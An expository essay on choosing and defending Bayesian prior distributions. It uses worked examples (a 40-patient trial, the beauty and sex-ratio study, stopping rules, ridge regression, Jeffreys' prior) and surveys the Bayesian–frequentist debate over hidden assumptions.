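# Choosing, eliciting and defending prior distributions

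## What a prior distribution does in an analysis

Bayesian statistics uses probability distributions to describe uncertainty about unknown quantities. An analyst starts with a prior distribution (or prior), which describes the uncertainty about a quantity without using the data at hand. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which describes the uncertainty that remains.

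An analyst may build a prior from earlier studies, elicit it from an expert in a structured interview, or take it from a general rule that doesn't depend on the particular problem. Two people with the same data and different priors can reach different conclusions, so most criticism of Bayesian methods is about the prior. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, calls the use of a prior "the main feature distinguishing Bayesian from frequentist approaches". Frequentist statistics is the older standard in medicine and most of science.

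### Bayes' theorem

A parameter is an unknown quantity in a statistical model. Take a trial in which 40 patients receive a treatment and 18 of them respond. The parameter is θ, the probability that a patient of this kind responds. If the patients respond independently of one another and all share the same θ, the probability of exactly 18 responses is

p(y | θ) = C(40, 18) · θ¹⁸ · (1 − θ)²²

where y stands for the data and C(40, 18) counts the ways of picking 18 patients out of 40. With the data fixed and θ free to vary, this expression is the likelihood. It is largest at θ = 18/40 = 0.45 and falls away on both sides.

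A likelihood ratio compares two values of θ. The result is about 7.3 times as probable if θ is 0.45 as it would be if θ were 0.30, because (0.45/0.30)¹⁸ × (0.55/0.70)²² ≈ 7.3. Which value is more probable also depends on the prior odds. A doctor who had thought 0.30 four times as likely as 0.45 would multiply odds of 1 to 4 by 7.3 and finish at about 1.8 to 1 in favour of 0.45, while one who began at even odds would finish at 7.3 to 1.

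Bayes' theorem does this for every value of θ at once:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) · p(θ) / p(y)

Here p(θ) is the prior and p(θ | y) the posterior. The denominator p(y) is the same for every θ and only scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The posterior is therefore proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

### Updating by hand

The arithmetic is easiest with a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to θ^(a−1) · (1 − θ)^(b−1) and its mean is a/(a + b). Multiplying this density by the likelihood only adds exponents, so a Beta(a, b) prior with y responses among n patients gives a Beta(a + y, b + n − y) posterior.

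Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every value of θ has the same density. After 18 responses and 22 non-responses, the posterior is Beta(19, 23). Its mean is 19/42, or about 0.45, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.31 and 0.60, a range called a 95% credible interval.

Now suppose the analyst expected a response rate of about 0.35, give or take 0.10. Beta(7.6, 14.1) has that mean and standard deviation. The posterior is Beta(25.6, 36.1), with a mean of 25.6/61.7, or about 0.41, and a credible interval from 0.30 to 0.54. The estimate has moved from the observed rate of 0.45 towards the prior mean of 0.35, which statisticians call shrinkage, and the interval is narrower because the prior added information. In effect, the prior adds 7.6 imaginary responders and 14.1 imaginary non-responders, so its effective sample size is 21.7 patients. The posterior mean is the average of 0.35 and 0.45, with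 weights of 21.7 and 40.

Many estimates have random errors that follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped curve, and the same averaging then takes another form. Let the prior be normal with mean m and standard deviation s₀, and let the study give an estimate d with standard error s, the typical size of its random error. The precision of each is one divided by the square of its spread, and

posterior mean = (m/s₀² + d/s²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

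posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1/s₀² + 1/s²)

For the trial, d is 0.45 and s is √(0.45 × 0.55/40), or about 0.079. The data therefore have a precision of about 162, compared with 100 for the prior with standard deviation 0.10. The posterior mean is (100 × 0.35 + 162 × 0.45)/262, which is again about 0.41.

A frequentist analysis puts no distribution on θ and uses only the probability of data given a fixed value of θ. Frequentists judge a method by how it would perform over many repetitions of the study. The usual outputs are a p-value and a 95% confidence interval. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a stated hypothesis, commonly "no effect", were true. The confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For the trial, the textbook formula, 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.079, gives 0.30 to 0.60.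 This interval is nearly the same as the credible interval under the flat prior, but only the credible interval is a statement about where θ probably lies.

### The prior as a forecast of data

A prior over θ also implies a forecast of what the study will find. The prior predictive distribution is the distribution of data that the model and the prior together lead one to expect before seeing any data:

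p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

It amounts to drawing a value of θ from the prior and then drawing a data set from the model with that θ. Evaluated at the actual data, it is the denominator in Bayes' theorem. For a beta prior the integral has an exact answer, the beta-binomial distribution, which Hjort (2026), in *Overdispersed and Markovian Children*, writes out together with its mean and variance:

p(y) = C(n, y) · B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b)

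mean = n·p₀, variance = n·p₀(1 − p₀) + n(n − 1)·σ₀²

where B is the beta function, and p₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior. The last term is the extra spread that comes from not knowing θ. With Beta(7.6, 14.1) and 40 patients, the forecast is 14 responses with a standard deviation of 5. If θ were known to be exactly 0.35, the standard deviation would be 3. The observed 18 is well within the forecast. Under the flat prior every count from 0 to 40 has the same probability, 1/41, and few doctors would call no responses at all as likely as 16.

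The actual result has probability 0.054 under the first prior and 0.024 under the second. The ratio of these probabilities, about 2.2, is a Bayes factor, the counterpart of the likelihood ratio for hypotheses that each cover a range of values. Bayes factors need care because p(y) can depend on features of the prior that barely affect the posterior. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) gives an example with informative data and a parameter whose size is around 1. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 has almost no effect on the posterior but divides p(y) by about ten.

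Hjort himself applies the formula to births in nineteenth-century Saxony, where the beta distribution describes real variation between couples in their chance of having a girl. His records cover 38,495 families with at least eight children, including 264 with eight boys and 161 with eight girls. A model in which all couples share a single probability predicts about 192 and 117. The beta-binomial predicts 256 and 161, with the chance of a girl averaging 48.4% and a standard deviation between couples of 5.4 percentage points.

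### The sex-ratio study

Forty patients were enough to outweigh a fairly definite prior, but three thousand people can be too few, as a dispute over the sexes of children shows. In 2007 the evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa published *Beautiful parents have more daughters*. He used data on 2,972 respondents to a long-running American survey, which had recorded a rating of each person's attractiveness from 1 to 5 and, years later, the sex of their children. In the most attractive group, 56% of first-born children were girls, compared with 48% in the other groups. The p-value was .015, from which Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, calculated that the difference had a standard error of 3.3 percentage points.

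Gelman and colleagues took the estimate of 8 ± 3.3 points at face value, setting aside the complaint that Kanazawa had picked one comparison out of many, even though a regression on the whole rating scale showed no significant relation. They applied three priors to the difference between attractive parents and others in the probability of having a girl. The formula for the normal case reproduces their results. For example, a prior standard deviation of 0.5 gives a prior precision of 4. The precision of the data is 0.092, so the posterior mean is 8 × 0.092/4.092, or 0.18.

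| Prior for the difference (percentage points) | Weight on the data | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that attractive parents have more girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 8 | 3.3 | 99.2% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.18 | 0.49 | 64% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.09% | 0.007 | 0.10 | 53% |

The choice of prior therefore decides the answer, and the prior should match what people knew before the survey. Centring it at zero is open to challenge, since Kanazawa's theory predicted a direction. *Beautiful British parents have more daughters* restates the theory that parents with a heritable trait that helps daughters reproduce more than it helps sons should have more daughters. But Gelman (2013), in *Of beauty, sex, and power*, points out that the evolutionary argument can also predict the opposite, since raters may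 find beauty in members of wealthy, dominant groups, and power could help sons more than daughters.

The width has better evidence behind it. The share of girls among births stays close to 48.5% across populations and periods. Gelman and Carlin cite differences by race, parents' age, season and similar factors that range from under 0.3 to about 2 percentage points, with shifts of up to 3 points in poverty and famine. Gelman, replying to readers in American Scientist (2009), put the plausible effects of attractiveness at 0.1 to 1 point. By those figures, the prior with standard deviation 0.1 looks rather tight, since it leaves only a 5% chance of a difference above 0.2 points in either direction. It can be defended on the grounds that one interviewer's rating is a noisy measure of beauty, and noise dilutes any difference. A sceptic who doubts this can widen the standard deviation to 1 point.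 The posterior then has a standard deviation of 0.96 and a mean of 0.67, which is still only a twelfth of the published figure.

Three thousand respondents are not enough here because the weight on the data depends on the standard error relative to the spread of the prior, and sample size matters only through the standard error. In the drug trial, the standard error was 0.079 and the prior's standard deviation was 0.10, so the data got most of the weight. Here the standard error is more than six times the spread of even the prior with standard deviation 0.5. For two groups of n parents each, the standard error of a difference in proportions near one half is 0.5 × √(2/n). Three thousand people in equal groups would give a standard error of 1.8 points, but Kanazawa's was larger because his top group was much smaller than the rest. To measure a true difference of 0.1 points with a standard error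 of 0.05, a researcher would need 2 million parents in each group, and the total of 4 million is about the number of births recorded in the United States each year. (Gelman and Carlin print 500,000 per group, but their formula gives 2 million.)

Gelman and Carlin reach a similar conclusion without using a posterior distribution. With a standard error of 3.3, an estimate is statistically significant only if it is more than 6.5 points from zero. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and on average overstate the size of the difference 25-fold. Their calculation still depends on a judgement, from outside the data, about which effects are plausible.

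Later data have not supported the claim. Gelman counted the children of the people on *People* magazine's yearly lists of the fifty most beautiful. Girls made up 56.6% of the children for the 1995 and 1996 lists, but 47.7% for all six lists from 1995 to 2000, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The sample is too small to refute an effect of one point, but it shows how easily an excess of 8 points can appear in two years of data and disappear when more years are added.

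Hjort's spread of 5.4 points describes individual couples, and the averages of large groups differ far less, so it is not evidence that beauty could have a large effect. Even the variation between couples is in dispute. Lok and Schnitzer (2025), in *Sex at birth could well be a biological coin toss*, responded to a claim that American nurses' families show it. Parents of two boys or two girls were more likely to have a third child than parents of one of each (43% against 35%). Among families with at least three children, this alone raises the expected share whose first three are the same sex from 25.1% to 27.4%, close to the observed 27.5%. Hjort's Saxon families all had at least eight children, so similar selection could explain part of his spread too.

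The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. Gelman and colleagues argue that modern analyses often fall outside those conditions. Researchers with more data ask about smaller effects and smaller subgroups, so the data on each question remain sparse. In some models, the prior remains influential no matter how much data are collected. For example, if the observations depend only on the sum of two parameters, the prior alone determines how that sum divides between them.

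### What analysts want from a prior

Analysts choose priors for different purposes, and Gelman and colleagues distinguish three.

A prior can record knowledge. Such a prior is called informative, and the analyst means it to affect the result. Beta(7.6, 14.1), which has a mean of about 0.35, would be informative if that figure came from earlier trials of the drug. The most demanding form, which Gelman and colleagues call maximalist, contains everything known about the problem before the measurement, and the analyst should be willing to bet on it. The FDA asks drug companies for more justification when they borrow outside information like this. It also describes skeptical priors, which give little probability to very large benefits and may suit a drug when closely related drugs have failed in trials.

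Other priors are chosen to stabilise the estimates. If 40 of 75 patients in a trial respond, most reasonable priors lead to much the same answer. If all 75 respond, the likelihood keeps rising up to a response rate of θ = 1, and a flat prior on the log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), gives a posterior with infinite area, which is not a probability distribution. Beta(1, 1) avoids this problem and gives a posterior mean of 76/77. Models with hundreds of parameters have many places where estimates can break down like this, and a common remedy is a weakly informative prior, which rules out absurd values but uses less than all that is known. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, use the term "regularizing" for priors chosen to make results smoother and more stable.

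A prior's remaining purpose is to represent ignorance. Bayes' theorem requires a prior, so an analyst who has no information to add, or wants to appear to add none, picks a default. The sex-ratio study shows the risk of doing so. The overall share of girls is 48.5%, so a flat prior over every possible difference runs from −48.5 to +51.5 points and puts 96% of its probability on differences larger than 2 points in either direction, which no demographer would accept. Mikkola and colleagues advise against practically flat priors for reasons like this. The FDA gives a milder warning, noting that data usually overwhelm such a prior, but that it can have a large effect on the estimate of a parameter when the data carry little information about that parameter.

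## Whether stating a prior exposes assumptions that other methods hide

A frequentist analysis of the 40-patient trial has no prior to defend. Many Bayesians answer that the frequentist has still judged what is plausible but hasn't stated the judgement. The best-known wording of this charge comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1976 essay *The Bayesian Influence, or How to Sweep Subjectivism under the Carpet*, which he later included in *Good Thinking* (1983).

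People often agree on the likelihood but not on the prior, and Bayes' theorem keeps the two separate. Good wants analysts to use this separation to show readers which part of a conclusion is open to dispute. The likelihood also takes judgement, because someone has to choose the statistical model. Good complains that the strict objectivist "will not volunteer the information that he uses judgment at all". Bayesians can also fail to disclose their judgements, and Good counts those who don't make their assumptions clear as bad subjectivists. He doesn't object to frequentist methods as such, and recommends them wherever they are good enough for the purpose.

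Gelman also complains of a double standard. In *Economists argue about Bayes* (2013), he recalls that statisticians in the late 1980s doubted any prior but accepted strong models of the data without question. In *Against overly restrictive definitions*, he argues that his priors are no more subjective than the normal distributions and logistic regressions found throughout frequentist textbooks.

### Judgements in a significance test

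The philosopher Jan Sprenger gives the charge more detail. Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, goes through the decisions behind an ordinary significance test, starting with the size of the study. Researchers plan for a certain power, which is the probability of a significant result if the effect has a stated size, and they have to decide which sizes are plausible. Suppose the standard treatment has a response rate p₀ of 0.30 and the planners want 80% power to detect a rate of p₁, using a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. The number of patients they need is roughly

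n = [(1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

This gives 44 patients if they hope for a rate of 0.50 and 77 if they hope for 0.45, so a team that recruits 40 has in effect assumed a large improvement.

Choosing between a one-sided and a two-sided test also means judging whether an effect in the opposite direction is a serious possibility. In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. He counted only success rates above chance as evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. His critics insisted on counting rates below chance as well, which doubles the p-value when the distribution is symmetric, from 0.04 to 0.08 for example.

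The critics also argued that such an extraordinary claim needed stronger evidence than the usual 0.05 threshold, and they were plainly relying on a low prior probability for precognition. Particle physicists already demand much stronger evidence than psychologists do, and waited for a five-standard-deviation result before announcing the Higgs boson.

Sprenger's remaining complaint is that a significance test can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it, which is awkward when the question is whether a drug is safe. This objection is weaker against frequentist statistics as a whole, because a narrow confidence interval around zero can rule out any effect large enough to matter. His other examples show that tests depend on judgements about plausibility, but they don't show that anyone hid those judgements, since a trial's protocol normally gives the planned sample size, the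 direction of the test and the threshold.

### The stopping-rule example

The harder case to answer involves a judgement that the data don't record. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist on rationality, presents it in *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, crediting Steven Goodman. Someone flips a coin six times and gets five tails and then a head. The p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair depends on what the person had planned.

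If the plan was to flip six times and count tails, the results at least as extreme are five tails, which can happen in 6 ways, and six tails, which can happen in 1:

p = (6 + 1)/2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 0.11

If the plan was to keep flipping until the first head, the results at least as extreme are all those that begin with five tails:

p = (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

By the usual threshold, only the second result is significant. Let q be the probability of tails. The likelihood is 6q⁵(1 − q) under the first plan, since the head could have come at any of six places, and q⁵(1 − q) under the second. The factor of 6 is the same for every q, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem. Under either plan, the data are about 4.2 times as probable at q = 0.8 as at q = 0.5, and a flat prior leads to the same Beta(6, 2) posterior.

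Berger and Berry give a similar example in *Statistical Analysis and the Illusion of Objectivity* (1988), an imaginary trial in which vitamin C does better than a placebo in 13 of 17 matched pairs of patients. The p-value is 0.049 if the investigator planned to test 17 pairs, and 0.021 if the investigator planned to continue until each treatment had done better in at least four pairs. It is 0.085 if the investigator planned to add 27 more pairs if the first 17 were inconclusive, even though that second stage never took place. Berger and Berry call this kind of subjectivity "doubly dangerous" because few researchers notice it and because it comes from the investigator instead of the reader.

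Berger and Berry's own analysis also depends on a judgement, but the reader makes it. If a reader starts with even odds that vitamin C does nothing, that probability falls to 0.41 if they think it could do better in at most 60% of pairs, and to 0.21 if they would allow up to 90%. Berger and Berry plot the whole range so that readers can find their own position on it.

The plan often has a smaller effect than small samples suggest. For the trial with 18 responses, the one-sided p-value against a response rate of 0.30 is 0.032 if the plan was to treat 40 patients and 0.024 if it was to continue until 22 patients had failed to respond. But disagreements can be much wider in practice. Yudkowsky cites a medical trial, described by Colin Begg, for which different analyses produced p-values of 0.001, 0.051, 0.083, 0.28 and 0.62.

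### Priors implied by standard estimates

Some frequentist estimates are numerically identical to Bayesian ones, so it is possible to work out which prior would have produced them. Ridge regression is a clear example. An ordinary regression predicts an outcome yᵢ from several measurements xᵢⱼ by choosing the coefficients βⱼ that make the squared errors as small as possible. With many predictors, these estimates become unstable. Ridge regression steadies them by adding a penalty for large coefficients, and minimises

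Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

where the analyst chooses λ. Now suppose that the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, and that a Bayesian gives each coefficient an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The logarithm of the posterior is

ln p(β | y) = −(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² − (1/2τ²) Σⱼ βⱼ² + constant

Multiplying this by −2σ² gives the ridge expression with λ = σ²/τ², apart from the constant. The ridge estimate is therefore the mode, or peak, of the posterior. If σ is 10, an analyst who sets λ to 25 gets the same estimates as a Bayesian with τ = 2, who expects 95% of the coefficients to lie between about −4 and 4.

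The implied prior also depends on the units. If a predictor is a person's height in metres, a coefficient above 4 per metre is unlikely under this λ. If height is recorded in centimetres and λ stays the same, the threshold becomes 4 per centimetre, or 400 per metre. Analysts usually avoid this by rescaling every predictor to have the same spread, but then the prior depends partly on the spread of heights in the sample.

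A related method, the lasso, penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares and sets many of them to exactly zero. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, observe that it can be read as an assumption that few predictors matter. They also report that Robert Tibshirani, who invented the lasso, replied that the main reasons for using it are ease of computation and interpretation. His reply seems fair, because a frequentist who chose λ to predict new data well need not believe anything about the coefficients, even though the algebra proves that the penalised and Bayesian procedures give the same estimate.

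Ordinary confidence intervals have an implied prior as well. As the prior's standard deviation s₀ grows without limit in the normal formulas for the posterior, the posterior mean approaches d and the posterior standard deviation approaches s. The 95% credible interval then becomes d ± 1.96s, which is the usual confidence interval. The match is exact when the estimate is normal with a known standard error and the sample size was fixed in advance. It is approximate in most large samples, but the two intervals can differ greatly near a boundary. If all 40 patients had responded, the textbook formula would give 1.00 ± 0, whereas a flat prior on θ would give a credible interval from 0.91 to 1.00.

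Even when Bayesian and frequentist intervals agree numerically, they mean different things. In a 2010 paper that Mayo quotes in *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"*, David Cox and the philosopher Deborah Mayo argued that a Bayesian interval serves a frequentist's purpose only if its 95% is reinterpreted as a confidence level. Kanazawa's estimate of 8 ± 3.3 percentage points, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 14.5. A frequentist can treat this interval as the output of a procedure that is right 95% of the time without assuming a flat prior. But someone who reads it as a 95% chance that the true difference lies in that range has assumed a flat prior, which makes enormous differences in the sex ratio likely. Many readers of scientific papers probably read intervals this way.

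### The defence from error control

Mayo (2019) answers Good directly in *(Full) Excerpt of Excursion 4 Tour I*, part of her book on statistical testing. She accepts that one could put "someone judges that" in front of any statement, but argues that, because this works for every statement, it can't help distinguish a well-tested claim from a badly tested one. She cares instead about whether critics can work out how a choice affected the result.

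The trial illustrates her point. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects a response rate of 0.30 only if at least 18 of the 40 patients respond. If the true rate is 0.40, the chance of that is only 31%, so fewer than 18 responses would be weak evidence that the drug has no advantage. Anyone can calculate that chance without knowing why the company chose 40 patients, which may have been to save money or through carelessness.

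Mayo treats stopping rules in the same way. A frequentist wants to know when the experimenter planned to stop because the plan changes how often the method goes wrong, as Yudkowsky's own simulation shows. He had a program flip a fair coin up to 500 times and calculate a p-value after every flip. In 30% of runs the p-value fell below 0.05 at some point, and in 9% it fell below 0.01. Yudkowsky blames the p-value, since nobody can look inside an experimenter's head to check the plan. Mayo would say that ignoring the plan hides a rise in the false alarm rate from 5% to 30%. Researchers can also register the plan before the study begins so that others can check it.

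Yudkowsky ran a second simulation that stopped once the data favoured a particular alternative, a coin with a 55% bias, by 20 to 1. Only 3.2% of fair coins ever reached that ratio, and only 0.3% reached 100 to 1. These figures are low because of a theorem that if a hypothesis is true, the probability that the likelihood ratio against it ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however the experimenter decides when to stop. The limits here are therefore 5% and 1%.

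Some Bayesian methods lack this protection. With normal data and a flat prior, the credible interval is identical to the confidence interval after every observation. An experimenter who keeps collecting data until the interval excludes zero will therefore eventually succeed, even if the true effect is exactly zero. Bayesians usually answer that 95% of the credible intervals will contain the truth under any stopping rule, provided that true effects vary from study to study as the prior describes. That answer fails for a prior spread evenly over an infinite range, because no actual set of effects could be distributed that way. It also guarantees coverage only on average over many effects, whereas frequentists want a limit on errors for each possible value of the effect, including zero. The posterior therefore depends on a plausible prior, much as the p-value depends on an honest account of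 the stopping plan.

Cox offers a different reason for keeping priors out of the analysis. In a published conversation with Mayo, he describes how the statistician Ronald Fisher used prior knowledge to design good experiments, then analysed them in a way that would be valid even if that knowledge was wrong. Cox worries about surgeons who say they are 99% sure that an operation works when nobody has asked where the 99% came from. Mayo worries similarly about a journalist who thinks the risks of genetically modified food are exaggerated. If the journalist reports only a posterior, readers can't tell whether the data alone pointed to a greater risk.

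Publishing the prior and the likelihood alongside the posterior would answer much of this objection, though Mayo doubts that untrained readers could disentangle a complicated prior. The objection is also weaker when the background knowledge is good. Gelman replied to Cox that prior information can be much stronger than the data, as it was in the sex-ratio study. Mayo accepts that critics should use well-tested background knowledge when they examine a result. She and Gelman could therefore both reject Kanazawa's 8 points, Gelman by including the demographic evidence in the estimate and Mayo by using it to challenge the study.

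### Guarantees without a prior

Jacob Steinhardt, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, denies that frequentist methods hide their assumptions. His main example comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a forecast, see the outcome and then forecast again. A gambler bets on T horse races and can see what N other people are doing before each one. Each person loses between 0 and 1 in every race. The gambler's regret is the difference between the gambler's total loss L and the total loss L* of the best of these advisers:

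regret = L − L*

A simple algorithm keeps this small. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1. The gambler divides each stake among the advisers' bets in proportion to their weights, and afterwards multiplies the weight of an adviser who lost ℓ by e^(−ηℓ), where η is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. Call the sum of the weights after T races W. It is at least as large as the best adviser's weight, e^(−ηL*). It also shrinks whenever the gambler loses, and a standard inequality turns this into an upper limit:

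e^(−ηL*) ≤ W ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and then

regret ≤ √(T · ln N / 2)

With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, the regret is at most 322, or about 0.03 per race. The proof uses no assumption about how the races turn out, so the bound holds even if the results depend on one another or an opponent arranges them to hurt the gambler.

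Steinhardt then compares what each school assumes and promises. The frequentist assumes that at least one model in a stated collection predicts well, and promises to do nearly as well as that model. The Bayesian, as he puts it, assumes that the data were generated from the prior, and promises to do at least as well as any other method. He objects to calling the Bayesian assumption explicit because it can be very hard to see how a prior behaves. He also argues that the assumption is rarely true, so when a Bayesian method works well it must be relying on something unstated.

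The second objection has at least a partial answer in the mathematics of regret. Let a forecaster's loss be −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A Bayesian who considers N models and gives each a prior probability of 1/N assigns the data the average of the models' probabilities. That average can't be less than 1/N times p*(y), the probability under the best model:

p(y) ≥ p*(y)/N, and so −ln p(y) ≤ −ln p*(y) + ln N

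The Bayesian's total loss is therefore at most ln N more than the best model's, whatever process produced the data. With a thousand models, ln N is 6.9, however many observations there are. Steinhardt himself notes that for this kind of loss the algorithm with a regret bound is ordinary Bayesian updating. The Bayesian needs one good model in the collection, much as the gambler needs one good adviser. The gambler's equal starting weights act as a prior, because giving an adviser a larger share of the total weight at the start would lower the bound on the gambler's extra loss relative to that adviser.

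A regret bound guarantees only that the gambler will do little worse than the best adviser, which is of little use if none of the advisers knows anything about horses. Someone also had to choose the advisers and the measure of loss. In the trial, a bound on the error of a long series of forecasts doesn't locate the response rate θ. A confidence interval gives a range for θ, but its guarantee depends on a model for the data. Steinhardt has shown that a frequentist can state assumptions as openly as any Bayesian, but his best example concerns prediction, whereas much of the argument about priors concerns estimation.

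### What a reader can learn from a written prior

Part of the dispute comes from treating openness as all that objectivity requires. Gelman and Hennig propose replacing the word "objectivity" with the more specific virtues of transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjectivity" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They state that "transparency is not enough", and they don't accept an analyst's belief as sufficient reason for setting a parameter to 2.5. The analyst should explain how the choice serves the purpose of the study, and connect it to evidence where possible.

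By these standards, printing Beta(7.6, 14.1) in a report on the trial makes the prior transparent, but doesn't give other researchers enough information to agree with it or judge its impartiality. They would also need to know which earlier trials suggested a response rate of 0.35, and whether the analyst had left out trials with higher rates. The prior is connected to observable reality, since it implies a forecast that the trial can check. A significance test with a registered protocol can be equally open and still rest on a foolish guess about the size of the effect.

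Good's charge holds up best as a claim about inspection, because critics can examine and replace a written prior but not a judgement that nobody recorded. But Steinhardt is right that people can read a prior without understanding it. Suppose a model predicts each patient's response from ten yes-or-no characteristics, starting from even odds, and each characteristic adds a coefficient to the log-odds. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each coefficient looks modest. For a patient with one characteristic, the chance that the response rate is below 5% or above 95% is only 0.3%. For a patient with all ten, the standard deviation of the log-odds is √10, or about 3.2, and the chance of such an extreme rate is 35%. Few readers would see that in the formula. Good knew of this problem and recommended imagining possible results, working out the posterior for each, and changing the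 prior if the answers were absurd.

Stating a prior also does not reveal mistakes in the likelihood, which Bayesians and frequentists usually share. Both analyses of the trial assume that the patients respond independently with the same probability. Suppose the patients came from four clinics, ten from each, and the responses of two patients at the same clinic had a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the observed response rate would be larger by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the 40 patients would provide only as much information as 28 independent ones. The confidence interval would widen from 0.30–0.60 to 0.26–0.64, and the credible interval under a flat prior would widen by a similar amount. Hjort could detect a failure of the same assumption in the Saxon birth records because he had data on 38,495 families. Four clinics are far too few to reveal a correlation of 0.05, so analysts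 of either school would have to judge from other trials whether to allow for one.

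## Default priors and what they assume

An analyst who has no particular knowledge to put in a prior can choose one by a general rule. Statisticians have proposed such rules since the eighteenth century and have called the results noninformative, objective or reference priors. Each rule still rests on an assumption, which matters most when the data are sparse.

### The principle of indifference

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. It suits a die, which has six obvious outcomes. A continuous quantity has no such list of outcomes, so the analyst has to choose a scale on which to spread the probability evenly. A prior that is even on one scale is usually uneven on another.

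Suppose a pump fails to start with probability p. A uniform prior on p gives a 50% chance that p is below 0.5. Suppose the plant also has an identical backup pump that fails independently, so that both fail with probability p². An analyst could just as well claim ignorance about p² and put the uniform prior on p² instead. Since p is below 0.5 exactly when p² is below 0.25, this prior gives a 25% chance that p is below 0.5.

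University courses still teach the uniform prior for this problem. Zio (2026), in *Non informative Priors*, suggests it as a way to "let the data speak for itself" and works through a pump that failed twice in 1,000 tests. The posterior is Beta(3, 999), with mean 0.0030. A uniform prior on p² is the same as a Beta(2, 1) prior on p, which gives a Beta(4, 999) posterior with mean 0.0040. Even after a thousand tests, the choice of scale changes the estimate by a third, because only two failed. In the 40-patient trial, the same change moves the estimate only from 0.45 to 0.47.

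Thomas Bayes had a subtler argument for the flat prior. As Berger, Bernardo and Sun recount in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, he wanted every possible count of successes to be equally probable in advance, and a flat prior has that effect. But an engineer who tests pumps in pairs could want the same for the number of pairs in which both fail, and that requires a flat prior on p², where p is the probability that a pump fails. Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose use of flat priors dominated statistics for over a century, advised choosing a scale on which the values really are equally likely, which requires the analyst to already know something about the quantity.

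The philosopher John Norton goes further, arguing in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2006) that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. A completely ignorant person would have the same degree of belief in "p is below 0.5" as in each of its parts, such as "p is below 0.25" and "p is between 0.25 and 0.5". Probabilities can't work like this, since the probability of the whole is the sum of the probabilities of the parts. If Norton is right, no default prior represents ignorance, and statisticians can only judge each one by how well it works.

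### Jeffreys' prior

In the 1940s the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published a rule that gives the same answer on every scale. It uses the Fisher information I(θ), which measures how sharply the data can be expected to distinguish θ from nearby values:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) = −E[d² ln p(y | θ)/dθ²]

The symbol E stands for the average over all the data sets that the experiment could produce. For y responses among n patients,

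ln p(y | θ) = y ln θ + (n − y) ln(1 − θ) + constant

and the second derivative is −y/θ² − (n − y)/(1 − θ)². The average of y is nθ, so

I(θ) = n/θ + n/(1 − θ) = n/(θ(1 − θ))

p(θ) ∝ θ^(−1/2) · (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

This is Beta(1/2, 1/2). It gives a mean of 0.45 for the trial and 0.0025 for the pump.

If φ is any other way of expressing θ, the chain rule gives I(φ) = I(θ) · (dθ/dφ)². So √I changes by |dθ/dφ|, the factor that converts a probability density for θ into one for φ. The scale therefore no longer matters, and an engineer who applies the rule to p² gets the same posterior as one who applies it to p.

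Jeffreys' prior works best in ordinary models with one parameter. Berger and colleagues explain that in these models, the frequentist coverage of its one-sided credible intervals approaches the stated level faster than under any other prior. This is a reason to trust the procedure, but it doesn't make the prior a plausible belief. Jeffreys' prior for a proportion, Beta(1/2, 1/2), puts 13% of its probability on values below 1% or above 99%, compared with 2% for the flat prior. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) questions whether anyone without real knowledge thinks extreme values are so much more probable than middle ones.

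The rule can fail badly with many parameters. Berger and colleagues imagine a table with 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys' prior in effect adds half an observation to every category, or 500 in all. The category with two of the three observations gets an estimated probability of 2.5/503, or about 0.005, and the empty categories together get more than 99%. Jeffreys himself departed from the rule when estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution, because it gave the wrong number of degrees of freedom.

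### Dependence on the stopping plan

Jeffreys' prior depends on the experiment's design because the Fisher information averages over data sets that the experiment could have produced. Sun and Berger (2008) give the adjustment for a model with one parameter in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*. If the number of observations N depends on the results, the analyst multiplies the usual Jeffreys prior by √E(N | θ).

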